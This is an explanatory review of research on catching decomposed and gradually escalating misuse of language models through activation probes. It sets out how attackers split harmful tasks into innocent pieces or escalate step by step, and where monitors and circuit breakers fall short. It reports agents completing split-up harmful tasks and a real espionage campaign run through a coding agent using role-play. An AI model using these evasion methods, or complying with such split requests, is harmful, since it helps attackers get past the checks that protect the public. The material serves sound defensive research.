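# Detecting decomposed and gradually escalating misuse from a language model's internal activations

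## What are decomposed and escalating misuse, and what is an internal harm signal?

Developers train the large language models behind chat services to decline help with weapons, fraud and other serious harm. Operators often add a filter, a separate classifier that checks each message, alone or with its reply, and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Both safeguards work best when the harm is visible in the current request, but a user can hide it. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In an escalating conversation, the user moves in small steps from harmless questions to a request the model would normally refuse.

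Most attempts to detect either pattern give a monitor more text to read. Other researchers look for signs of the requests' purpose in the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text.

### Decomposition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition in a few symbols. Let h be a harmful intent. The user splits h into a sequence of k sub-requests, S = ⟨q₁, …, qₖ⟩, such that

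q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The sign ⊨ means "accomplishes". The sub-requests achieve h together, but no single one achieves it alone. As a harmless example, someone planning a surprise party might ask which restaurants seat twenty, then how to make a cake without nuts, then how long the drive from a certain office takes at six o'clock. Someone with no party in mind could ask any one of these questions, but the three answers together provide most of the plan.

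*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) catalogues tasks that an attacker has reason to split up. A task qualifies only if the service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own weaker model cannot complete it unaided, and a classifier should approve every piece when it sees that piece alone. The catalogue has 91 such tasks, made up of 365 requests, and the researchers also collected 11,393 benign requests from ordinary users for the same functions. Even an ideal classifier that sees one request at a time would have no grounds for treating the two groups differently.

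Real cases exist, but there is little public documentation of them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a threat report on people who sought remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. A single request might be for a cover letter. The paper also cites the January 2025 bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel. The perpetrator had asked ChatGPT factual and legal questions without asking outright how to build a bomb. The reported questions fit the pattern, but they don't establish that the perpetrator divided them up to avoid a refusal.

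Some papers, including *Magnet* (2026), which covers misuse across separate sessions, use the word "mosaic" for the same thing. Test data also tend not to fit the definition exactly. The harmful sequences in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues run from three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. In many of the finished conversations, the model, acting as an agent with tools, takes a concretely harmful step several sub-requests before the goal is completed. A monitor can then succeed by spotting that one step, without combining evidence across sub-requests.

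### Escalation

The best-studied method of escalation is Crescendo, in which each message looks benign and builds on the model's previous answers. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent such conversations internally. Their paper, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, gives a four-turn example about the Winter War of 1939–1940 between Finland and the Soviet Union. The user asks what the Finns used for defence, then about homemade defences, then about one improvised weapon, and finally how the Finns made it. The models in the study refuse when asked directly how to make the weapon. In this example, the request is a follow-up question about history, and it refers to the weapon only by a pronoun.

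An escalating conversation ends with an answer that the model should not have given, and someone who saw only that answer might well recognise it as harmful. A decomposition attack need not contain any such answer because, as Sun and colleagues put it, the harm appears only in the composition. A detector can catch escalation by detecting the drift early or by identifying the last step as harmful despite the innocuous turns before it. To catch a decomposition in which every piece is acceptable on its own, it has to assess the pieces together.

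Both patterns involve cumulative intent, the purpose that the messages of a conversation serve together, as opposed to the apparent purpose of any one of them. *THRD* (2026), which presents a defence against multi-turn attacks, uses the term for what can be inferred by analysing the conversation in chronological order. *TRACE* (2026) provides something closer to a test. Its scoring rules raise a conversation's score if the pattern of turns has made a harmful direction apparent beyond what any single turn would suggest, even if the current question has a harmless answer.

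Cumulative intent is still an inference about a person, and the text may not be enough to confirm it. A student of Finnish history could have typed the same four questions. A detector that works from the conversation, using either the text or the model's activations, cannot distinguish that student from someone who typed identical text for a worse purpose. It can detect at most the purpose that the messages suggest.

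### Where the pieces lie

The pieces of a harmful task can all be in one prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this a reconstruction attack. The harmful request is split into fragments across a longer, benign text, and the model puts it back together. The pieces can also be spread across the turns of one conversation, as in the Winter War example, or across separate sessions, possibly under separate accounts. In the experiments in *Magnet*, a newly started assistant handles each subtask with no shared history, so no assistant's context contains the full goal.

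A model's context, the text available to it when it produces a reply, limits what its activations can represent. If all the pieces of a decomposed request come in one prompt, or in a conversation short enough to fit in the context, the model has every piece by the time the last one arrives, though it may not combine them. If the pieces are spread across separate sessions, no single computation has all of them, so even a perfect reading of one session's activations would not recover the whole request.

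An operator could respond with a stateful monitor, which uses information from earlier messages or sessions to judge the current one. Brown and colleagues study such defences on the assumption that the service can follow a user under a stable account. Sun and colleagues drop that assumption and prove a limit on what the service can detect. Anything a service computes from the requests it has received, including the model's internal activations, cannot add information about what happens elsewhere. If two accounts look unrelated, the service cannot tell from those requests whether one person is combining the answers outside the service. The proof does not cover independent evidence, such as identity checks or records of what someone did with the answers. A good result for a single conversation is therefore not evidence that a monitor can detect misuse spread across separate accounts.

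### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the Llama-3-8B model family, in which each vector has 4,096 entries. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. The vectors a model computes for each token at each layer are its activations.

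Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through the stack as a communication channel, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth, then, the stream holds the token's original vector plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) writes a single layer as two additions. If x is the vector for one token on entering the layer, then

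x′ = x + a, and the vector leaving the layer is x′ + m,

where a comes from the attention module and m from the MLP, a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. (In the probe formula further down, a is the whole activation vector.)

Attention is the part of the model that matters most for harm spread over many messages, because it moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. In the final Winter War question, attention can add information to the pronoun's vector about the weapon named in an earlier turn, and in principle about the whole conversation. A signal of cumulative intent, if a model has one, would have to form through attention.

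### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The simplest and commonest is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·a + b).

Here a is an activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·a is the sum of each entry of a multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so −2 becomes about 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Since the model already computes its activations, this calculation adds very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes need about six orders of magnitude less computation than separate language-model monitors.

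To train a probe, researchers run texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" through the model, save the activations at a chosen layer, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself does not change. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tried an even simpler method on twelve small models. This method subtracts the average activations of 100 harmless prompts from the average activations of 100 harmful ones. The difference, called a harm direction, points from the harmless texts towards the harmful ones. A new prompt scores high if its activations lie far along that direction.

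A language model produces one activation vector per token, so a probe that classifies a long text has to combine many scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared several methods, including the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and weighted averages that the probe learns. Using the last token alone consistently performed badly in their tests, where the label often depended on the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window during training, so that a single token with an extremely high score doesn't cause the whole exchange to be flagged. Other studies, such as Bullwinkel and colleagues', apply a small neural network to the activations instead of a linear formula.

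A probe learns whatever distinguishes the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in one standard collection all end in a full stop, while the harmless ones from another mostly do not, and had to strip the punctuation because it alone would have separated the two sets almost perfectly. The training examples are also often single requests, as in Llorente-Saguer's data, and Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange as a whole. Good results on such data therefore do not show that a probe can follow a purpose over ten turns.

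### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

A detector turns a score into a decision by flagging any case that scores above a threshold. Suppose a probe scores four harmful conversations at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four harmful conversations and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, is then 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers that rate to zero, but the probe then catches only two of the four harmful conversations.

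AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice, because an operator can flag only a small part of harmless traffic. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which look for high-stakes conversations (a wider category than harmful ones), reached a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, the best probe caught only 43% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. Llorente-Saguer reports that his best method had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80% of cases, while a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier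 with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30%. When harmful conversations are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, a detector that caught 43% of them at a 1% false-positive rate would raise 43 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Comparing catch rates across papers also requires checking how many false positives each one allows. Pramod and colleagues, whose monitors read text rather than activations, allow false positives on up to 10% of harmless conversations. In a trial on real traffic, the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of all traffic, counting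 both correct and mistaken flags.

These methods can show that a single harmful request is detectable from a model's activations. With decomposed and escalating misuse, it is harder to determine whether the activations reflect the combined meaning of the messages or only the content of each one.

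## Why do filters that judge one exchange miss harm spread over many?

A filter that judges one request at a time gives the same verdict to everyone who sends that request. Suppose a service wanted to prevent surprise parties, and someone asked which restaurants seat twenty. Allowing the question would help a person planning a surprise party, but blocking it would also turn away people organising weddings and office dinners. A more accurate filter would have the same problem, because the difference between these people lies in what they ask before and afterwards.

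Suppose a filter that sees one request at a time flags request x with probability f(x). Its catch rate is the average of f(x) over the pieces of harmful tasks, and its false-positive rate is the average over innocent requests. If both groups contain the same requests in the same proportions, the two averages are equal at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5. In practice the groups overlap only in part, since the pieces of a harmful task may have odd wording or keep returning to a sensitive subject. A single-exchange filter can detect decomposition only through these differences. Adding the reply to the filter's input, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, helps only if the reply reveals something that the request did not.

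A filter that judges one exchange at a time misses many escalating conversations, even though these end in a harmful reply, which should make them easier to catch. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, also does badly on conversations that draw out private information over several turns.

### Forbidden answers from permitted ones

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) stated the argument mathematically in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Most safety tests assume an attacker who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, which a check on each output can in principle stop. Glukhov and colleagues consider an attacker who wants information and works out the forbidden answer from permitted ones. They compare this to an old problem in data privacy, where removing names from a dataset did not make people anonymous because a combination of ordinary attributes could still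 identify them.

Their measure of harm is how much the attacker learns:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchanges and p₁ the confidence afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, since the attacker still has almost no confidence in the correct answer.

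The experiment used multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, taken from WMDP, a dataset that stands in for hazardous knowledge. A small language model played the attacker while Llama Guard screened every request and reply. On the biology questions, decomposition by one such model leaked 0.95 on average, against 0.43 for an established jailbreak, which tries to get the model to answer the forbidden question itself. Decomposition also triggered fewer flags per attack (0.34 against 1.15). An attack typically took six exchanges. On chemistry, the same attacker's advantage was smaller (0.48 against 0.32) and not statistically significant.

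The paper also analyses a defence that limits the leak by returning the real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep an exchange's expected leakage below a limit ε, t can be at most ε divided by the worst-case leakage. If the worst case is 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, t can be at most 0.2, so an innocent user who asks such a question gets an answer no more than one time in five. Even when the answers are independent, ten questions can leak ten times as much as one, so keeping the total at 0.1 would mean lowering t to 0.02.

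Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound for any defence that limits leakage separately in each exchange. Roughly, the more an innocent user's question overlaps with an attacker's, the less the defence can let that user learn. They assume that the attacker can open a fresh context for each question, so the defence cannot take earlier questions into account. A monitor that remembers earlier questions could let innocent users learn more, if it can tell which questions belong together.

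The harmful step may also never reach the guarded service. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker with two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that complies but lacks the skill. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part to the capable model and the rest to the weak one. In one experiment with 300 cases, the attacker tried to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases and Claude 3 Opus alone in none, but together they succeeded in 42.7%.

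The gain depended on which models were paired. Mixtral 8x7B, another weak model, succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and at most 31.3% with help. GPT-4 judged success in all these cases and no human experts checked its judgements, but a few errors could not explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The capable model's operator would have received only ordinary programming requests, so even a filter with a record of every request would have had little evidence of misuse.

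### Questions worth splitting up

The WMDP questions were a poor test of what an attacker gains. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of them when asked directly, so an attacker has no reason to split them up, and splitting gave worse results than asking directly. An attacker also doesn't need a guarded model for something that a freely downloadable one can do. Brown and colleagues therefore measure uplift, the success rate of an attack on the strong model minus that of a weak, unguarded model working alone.

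Like the tasks that Sun and colleagues catalogued, the questions in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses had to be ones that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. Several strong models willing to answer also had to agree on each answer, as evidence that the question had a correct one. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met these criteria.

On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. Through decomposition, the attacker got 50.6% right. Crescendo reached 13.0% against the same model, and the best single-prompt jailbreak reached 18.7%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decomposition raised the rate from 3.0% to 46.0%, but one jailbreak did just as well. Decomposition also beat every jailbreak against o3 and GPT-4o, but not against the two models that scored highest on direct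 questions. Against one of those, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 82.0%, while the best jailbreaks reached 88.7%. The comparison with direct questions also overstates the benefit of decomposition, because refusals count as wrong answers and random guessing would score above 1.3%. The weak model's own score, which is close to guessing, is the fairer baseline. The fifty multiple-choice questions also measure access to knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

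Brown and colleagues also tested whether Llama Guard could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. After training on a fifth of the data, it reached 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. The pieces did not fully hide their origin, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and the trained filter could partly detect where they came from. However, the filter was trained on the attacker's own output, which a real operator would not have. A larger model with a memory of each user's most suspicious requests reached 0.86.

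When Brown and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's activations in two dimensions, jailbreak prompts fell near the questions that models refuse, while the pieces of decomposed requests fell mostly among the questions that models answer. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in each activation vector, so a probe might still separate the groups. But a probe applied to one request in isolation, like a single-request filter, can't distinguish a harmless request from an identically worded piece of a harmful one, because identical text produces identical activations.

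### Agents that complete the whole task

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether software agents, which can act as well as answer, would finish a harmful task when they received it in pieces. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model divided the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, about six per task.

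Three guard models that were not used to build the benchmark judged each subtask without seeing the other subtasks or the overall goal. They labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of subtasks benign on average. In a sample of 150, a human annotator agreed with the guards' labels at least 94% of the time, so the guards were mostly not missing harm that a person could see in a single subtask. Even at a flag rate of 3% per subtask, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one flag if the flags fell independently. How useful that is to an operator depends on how often the same guards flag ordinary office work.

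The agents then attempted every task twice, once as a single request and once as a series of subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a task as complete only if every required change had taken place, and as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole task | Refused, in pieces | Completed, whole task | Completed, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
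| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Opus 5's failures were errors in carrying out the work, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. These models did refuse more often, but refusals account for only 32% and 26% of their failures, respectively. Their lower completion rates are therefore weak evidence that newer models resist decomposition better, and the protection that errors provide could disappear as agents become more reliable. The tasks did require skill, since a small Llama model with its refusals removed accepted every whole task but completed none.

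The experimenters cleared the conversation between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Each agent could learn about earlier steps only from the changes they had left in files and databases. The low refusal rates therefore reflect a setting where nothing in the model's context let it connect the steps, and they don't show that it would have complied in one continuous conversation, where it could have connected them.

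Researchers also constructed both benchmarks using language models, which wrote the questions or task descriptions and produced the pieces. DecompBench covers only English-language tasks for agents with tools. Real attackers may divide their work less neatly, or know their subject well enough to divide it better.

### A documented campaign

The best-documented real case is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers gave it the work as small tasks that seemed innocent, without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

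The full report from Anthropic adds that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The tasks included scanning for vulnerabilities and checking credentials, which security professionals do when clients ask them to. A filter that blocked every such request would block those professionals too.

Besides splitting up the work, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic's full report describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude's cooperation, so we can't tell from this case how far the attackers would have got by splitting up the work alone. Anthropic reproduces none of the prompts, so outsiders can't check how innocent the pieces looked. The company eventually detected the activity because it was sustained, which only someone looking across many requests could have noticed. It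 then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them.

One campaign, even a large one, is weak evidence of how often people split up harmful tasks. Brown and colleagues call such attacks common in practice, but they support this with reports of individual incidents, and no measured rate for real traffic appears to be public. An operator would find it hard to measure the rate, because a count based on a single-exchange filter would leave out the cases in which every piece passed. A better count would require linking requests and inferring their joint purpose, which detection also requires.

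## What can a model's activations reveal about the purpose of a conversation?

An operator who wants to judge several requests together needs a source that combines information about all of them. Within one conversation, the model's activations can be that source, because chat models use causal attention, which lets the activations at each token draw on earlier tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t.

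In the surprise-party example, the activations for the restaurant question are the same whatever the user asks next, while those for the final question, about the drive, can reflect all three questions. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) makes the same point about a single request, which a model can represent as a whole only from the request's last token onward. A probe for cumulative intent therefore has to read late tokens. Averaging its scores over a whole conversation includes scores from tokens that the model processed before most of the evidence appeared.

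An earlier session can affect the activations only if the operator adds its text or a summary of it to the context, as happens in assistants with memory. Even then, the added context doesn't necessarily make a bad purpose easier to detect. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B's activations on harmful queries with and without retrieved personal memories. The activations lay close to those of known malicious requests without the memories, but moved towards the benign side when the memories were included. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for a similar shift in Crescendo conversations.

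The vector at a late token can also retain much of the conversation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of a standard language model. They found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six models. Design choices such as quantization, which rounds the model's numbers to save memory, can create exceptions. Otherwise, the last vector in principle identifies the entire conversation, including the first question. Their algorithm recovers the exact text, but it uses the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

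### Three conditions for detection

A probe can detect cumulative intent in the activations only if three conditions hold:

1. The evidence is in the context.
2. The model combines the evidence into a representation of purpose.
3. The probe's training has taught it to read that representation.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns only whether the model preserves the evidence internally. Like a transcript, a vector can preserve seven questions without containing any estimate of why someone asked them. A sufficiently complex probe might reconstruct the questions and estimate the purpose from them. But then the probe would be making the inference, and a monitor that reads the text could make it more easily.

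### How evidence of a purpose adds up

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine the evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, so the odds of malice before the conversation starts are 1 to 9,999. The user sends seven sub-requests, and a malicious user is three times as likely as a benign one to send each of them. If the requests are independent, meaning that among users of either kind, one request does not make another more or less likely, then each multiplies the odds by three.

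| Sub-requests seen | Odds of malice | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 to 9,999 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 27 to 9,999 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 243 to 9,999 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 9,999 | 18% |

Any one of the requests leaves the probability near 0.03%, too low to justify any action. All seven together multiply the odds by 3⁷ = 2,187 and raise the probability to about 18%. That might justify a closer look, but an operator who blocked every user with this record would be wrong about more than four in five of them. If each request were only twice as likely to come from a malicious user, rather than three times, all seven would raise the probability to only 1.3%. If each were equally likely from either kind of user, the probability would stay the same however many requests arrived.

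The starting odds matter just as much. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in real traffic but not in a benchmark built to study it. Their main set of decomposed tasks has 582 harmful conversations and 583 benign ones, so the starting odds are about 1 to 1. At those odds, the seven requests in the example would raise the probability of malice above 99.9%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

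log odds after = log odds before + log r₁ + … + log r₇,

where rᵢ is the ratio for request i. In the example, this is −9.21 + 7 × 1.099 = −1.52, and the sigmoid function from the probe formula converts −1.52 back to 0.18. If a model added the right amount along one direction of the residual stream with each message, a linear probe could therefore read the running total directly. Nothing guarantees that a model does this.

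Real sub-requests are seldom independent, because one question leads to another. The sum is still correct if each ratio takes the earlier requests into account:

rᵢ = P(qᵢ | earlier requests, malicious) / P(qᵢ | earlier requests, benign).

Suppose the seven requests cover three topics, and anyone who asks one question about a topic goes on to ask the rest, whatever their purpose. The follow-up questions then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add no evidence. Only the first question on each topic still multiplies the odds by three, so the probability is 0.27%. A monitor that treated all seven requests as independent would report 18%, about 66 times the correct figure.

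Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. Each of the seven requests might be equally common among malicious and benign users, while all seven appear together in one in a thousand conversations with malicious users and one in a million with benign users. Each request alone then has a ratio of 1, but the full set multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 1,000 and raises the probability to about 9%. This is the hardest kind of decomposition to detect because all the evidence is in the combination, so a monitor that scored the messages separately and added up the scores would detect nothing.

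### Whether models combine the evidence

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. If a user's purpose affects what the user will ask later, a belief state must include whatever the conversation reveals about that purpose. However, developers train language models to predict the next token, and a model can do that well without keeping a belief state.

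*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) includes a proof that next-token training does not guarantee that a model forms a belief state. For some kinds of sequence, a model can predict the next token even though its final vector is not a belief state, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens instead of carrying a complete summary forward. But next-token training can produce belief states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences generated by processes with known hidden states, and could read the correct beliefs about those states from the residual stream with a linear formula. These beliefs included information about the future beyond the next token. Conversations aren't generated by such simple, known processes, so the result doesn't show that chat models form belief states about their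 users.

In the closest harmless test of a chat model, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*) had three open-weight models play repeated games against an opponent of one of two hidden types. The prompt contained the full history of moves, and they tested whether a linear probe on its last token could identify the opponent's type. Like a user's purpose, the type is not stated in the text, and each move gives only weak evidence of it.

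When the two types differed only in how often they chose each action, and the prompt stated both frequencies, the probes were more than 75% accurate on the larger models, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate frequencies for two kinds of round, so the model had to track both and match them to a type. When the model had to work out each type's likely play from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. These models could represent each piece of information separately but had trouble combining them, which they would need to do when the parts of a decomposed task are revealing only in combination.

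Sobotka and colleagues also compared the change in the decoded belief after each move with the log ratio given by Bayes' rule. The two agreed fairly well early in the game, but by round 10 their correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had become too small. In the same model, the opponent's middle moves were harder to recover from the activations than the first and latest ones. If the same holds for conversations, a probe would underweight evidence from the middle of a long one. The analogy is imperfect because a player benefits from working out the opponent's type, whereas a chat model can often answer a harmless question equally well whatever the user's purpose.

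Other studies judge models by what they write. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models that answer without first reasoning in writing do not update their stated beliefs accurately. In *BayesBench* (2026), which covers seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger models identified types of user more accurately over several turns but could become overconfident in a task about biased coins. Stated beliefs may understate what the activations contain, because the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons by Sobotka and colleagues.

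Models also do worse at ordinary tasks when information is spread over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) broke complete instructions into parts and gave them to 15 models one turn at a time. In a puzzle about making snowballs, for example, one message gave the hourly rate and another mentioned the melting. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, and it dropped even in two-turn conversations. Some of the drop came from models answering too early and then sticking to their first attempt, so the result does not measure how well the activations combined the parts. But it does show that we can't assume a model uses information spread over several messages as well as it uses the same information in one.

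### What a probe has learned to read

A probe trained on single requests could learn a different direction than the one that separates a series of harmless questions asked for a harmful purpose from a series asked for a benign one. Finding the direction that separates the series requires training examples in which the purpose is clear only from the whole series.

Researchers also need to check that the model made the inference, because even a simple probe can make part of it itself. Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It nearly matched the activation probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting, but it stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type. The activation probe's success at identifying type therefore depended on something the model had computed. A similar test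 for cumulative intent would compare a probe on activations with an equally simple classifier given all the messages.

Sel, He and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Trojan-Speak* that probes detected encoded harmful content only in models able to decode it. This suggests that what a probe can detect depends on what the model has understood of a text. If that also holds for decomposed requests, a probe will miss a purpose that the model has not pieced together, even when every request is in the context. More capable models might then be easier to monitor through their activations, though results on encoded text alone can't establish that.

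### When innocent people send the same messages

Some failures would remain even if the model combined the evidence perfectly. Suppose one malicious user and ten legitimate users send exactly the same conversation, because the same questions come up in a legitimate project. No detector can identify the malicious user from the conversation alone. At best, it can estimate that one of the eleven is malicious, and then flag all of them or none.

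Stopping the attacker then means refusing innocent users too. Sun and colleagues calculated the rate of these refusals for single requests, using an ideal defender that knows exactly which pieces make up each harmful task but cannot tell an attacker's request from a benign one for the same thing. On their data, this defender had to refuse 2.2% of the matching benign requests to disrupt a quarter of the tasks and 17.5% to disrupt them all.

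Most conversations overlap only in part, so the limit is less absolute for them. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes judging every probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best prediction possible from a simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from all of it. No probe can beat the ceiling, because activations contain no information about the target beyond what is in the input. For cumulative intent, the floor could be the best score from judging each message separately, and the ceiling the best score from the whole conversation. A probe can show that the model has combined the messages only by scoring above that floor, so the gap between floor and ceiling limits how much it can show.

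Garg tested the idea on small models that had to infer a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. When the data changed, the share of the target's variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four-fifths of the gap between floor and ceiling, so the lower score did not by itself mean that the model had failed. A weak result from a probe for cumulative intent could likewise come from a model that fails to connect the messages or from messages that contain little evidence of their purpose. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because he had designed the process that produced the data. For real conversations, researchers can only estimate it, for instance from the best text monitor available. If that monitor falls short of the true ceiling, the probe will look better than it is.

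## Does an escalating conversation come to look benign inside the model?

In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether a harm probe trained on single requests also works on Crescendo conversations. The more of the conversation the model had in its context, the less harmful the probe rated the final answer, even though the answer's wording stayed the same.

They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with ordinary safety training, and a copy that a different team had hardened with circuit breakers. This defence changes a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

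### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the writing of the answer itself. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to minimise

c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful texts + c₂ × ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless texts.

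Here h₀ is an activation vector in the frozen copy, h is the matching vector in the copy under training, and c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each term. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The copies start identical, so the cosine starts at 1, and training pushes it towards 0 on harmful texts. The second term, the distance between the vectors, keeps the activations close to their original values on harmless texts, which include ordinary conversations and refusals.

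The changed activations are meant to disrupt any harmful answer the hardened model starts to give. When Bullwinkel and colleagues made five harmful requests directly, the model refused four in ordinary language and answered the fifth with strings of repeated words. They attribute the repetition to the circuit breakers.

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with single requests, using nine attacks and the plain harmful request. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate across these ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%, a reduction of about nine-tenths. Bullwinkel and colleagues then had a language model make 20 Crescendo attempts at each of ten harmful tasks, with up to ten turns per attempt. These attempts succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, a reduction of about a sixth.

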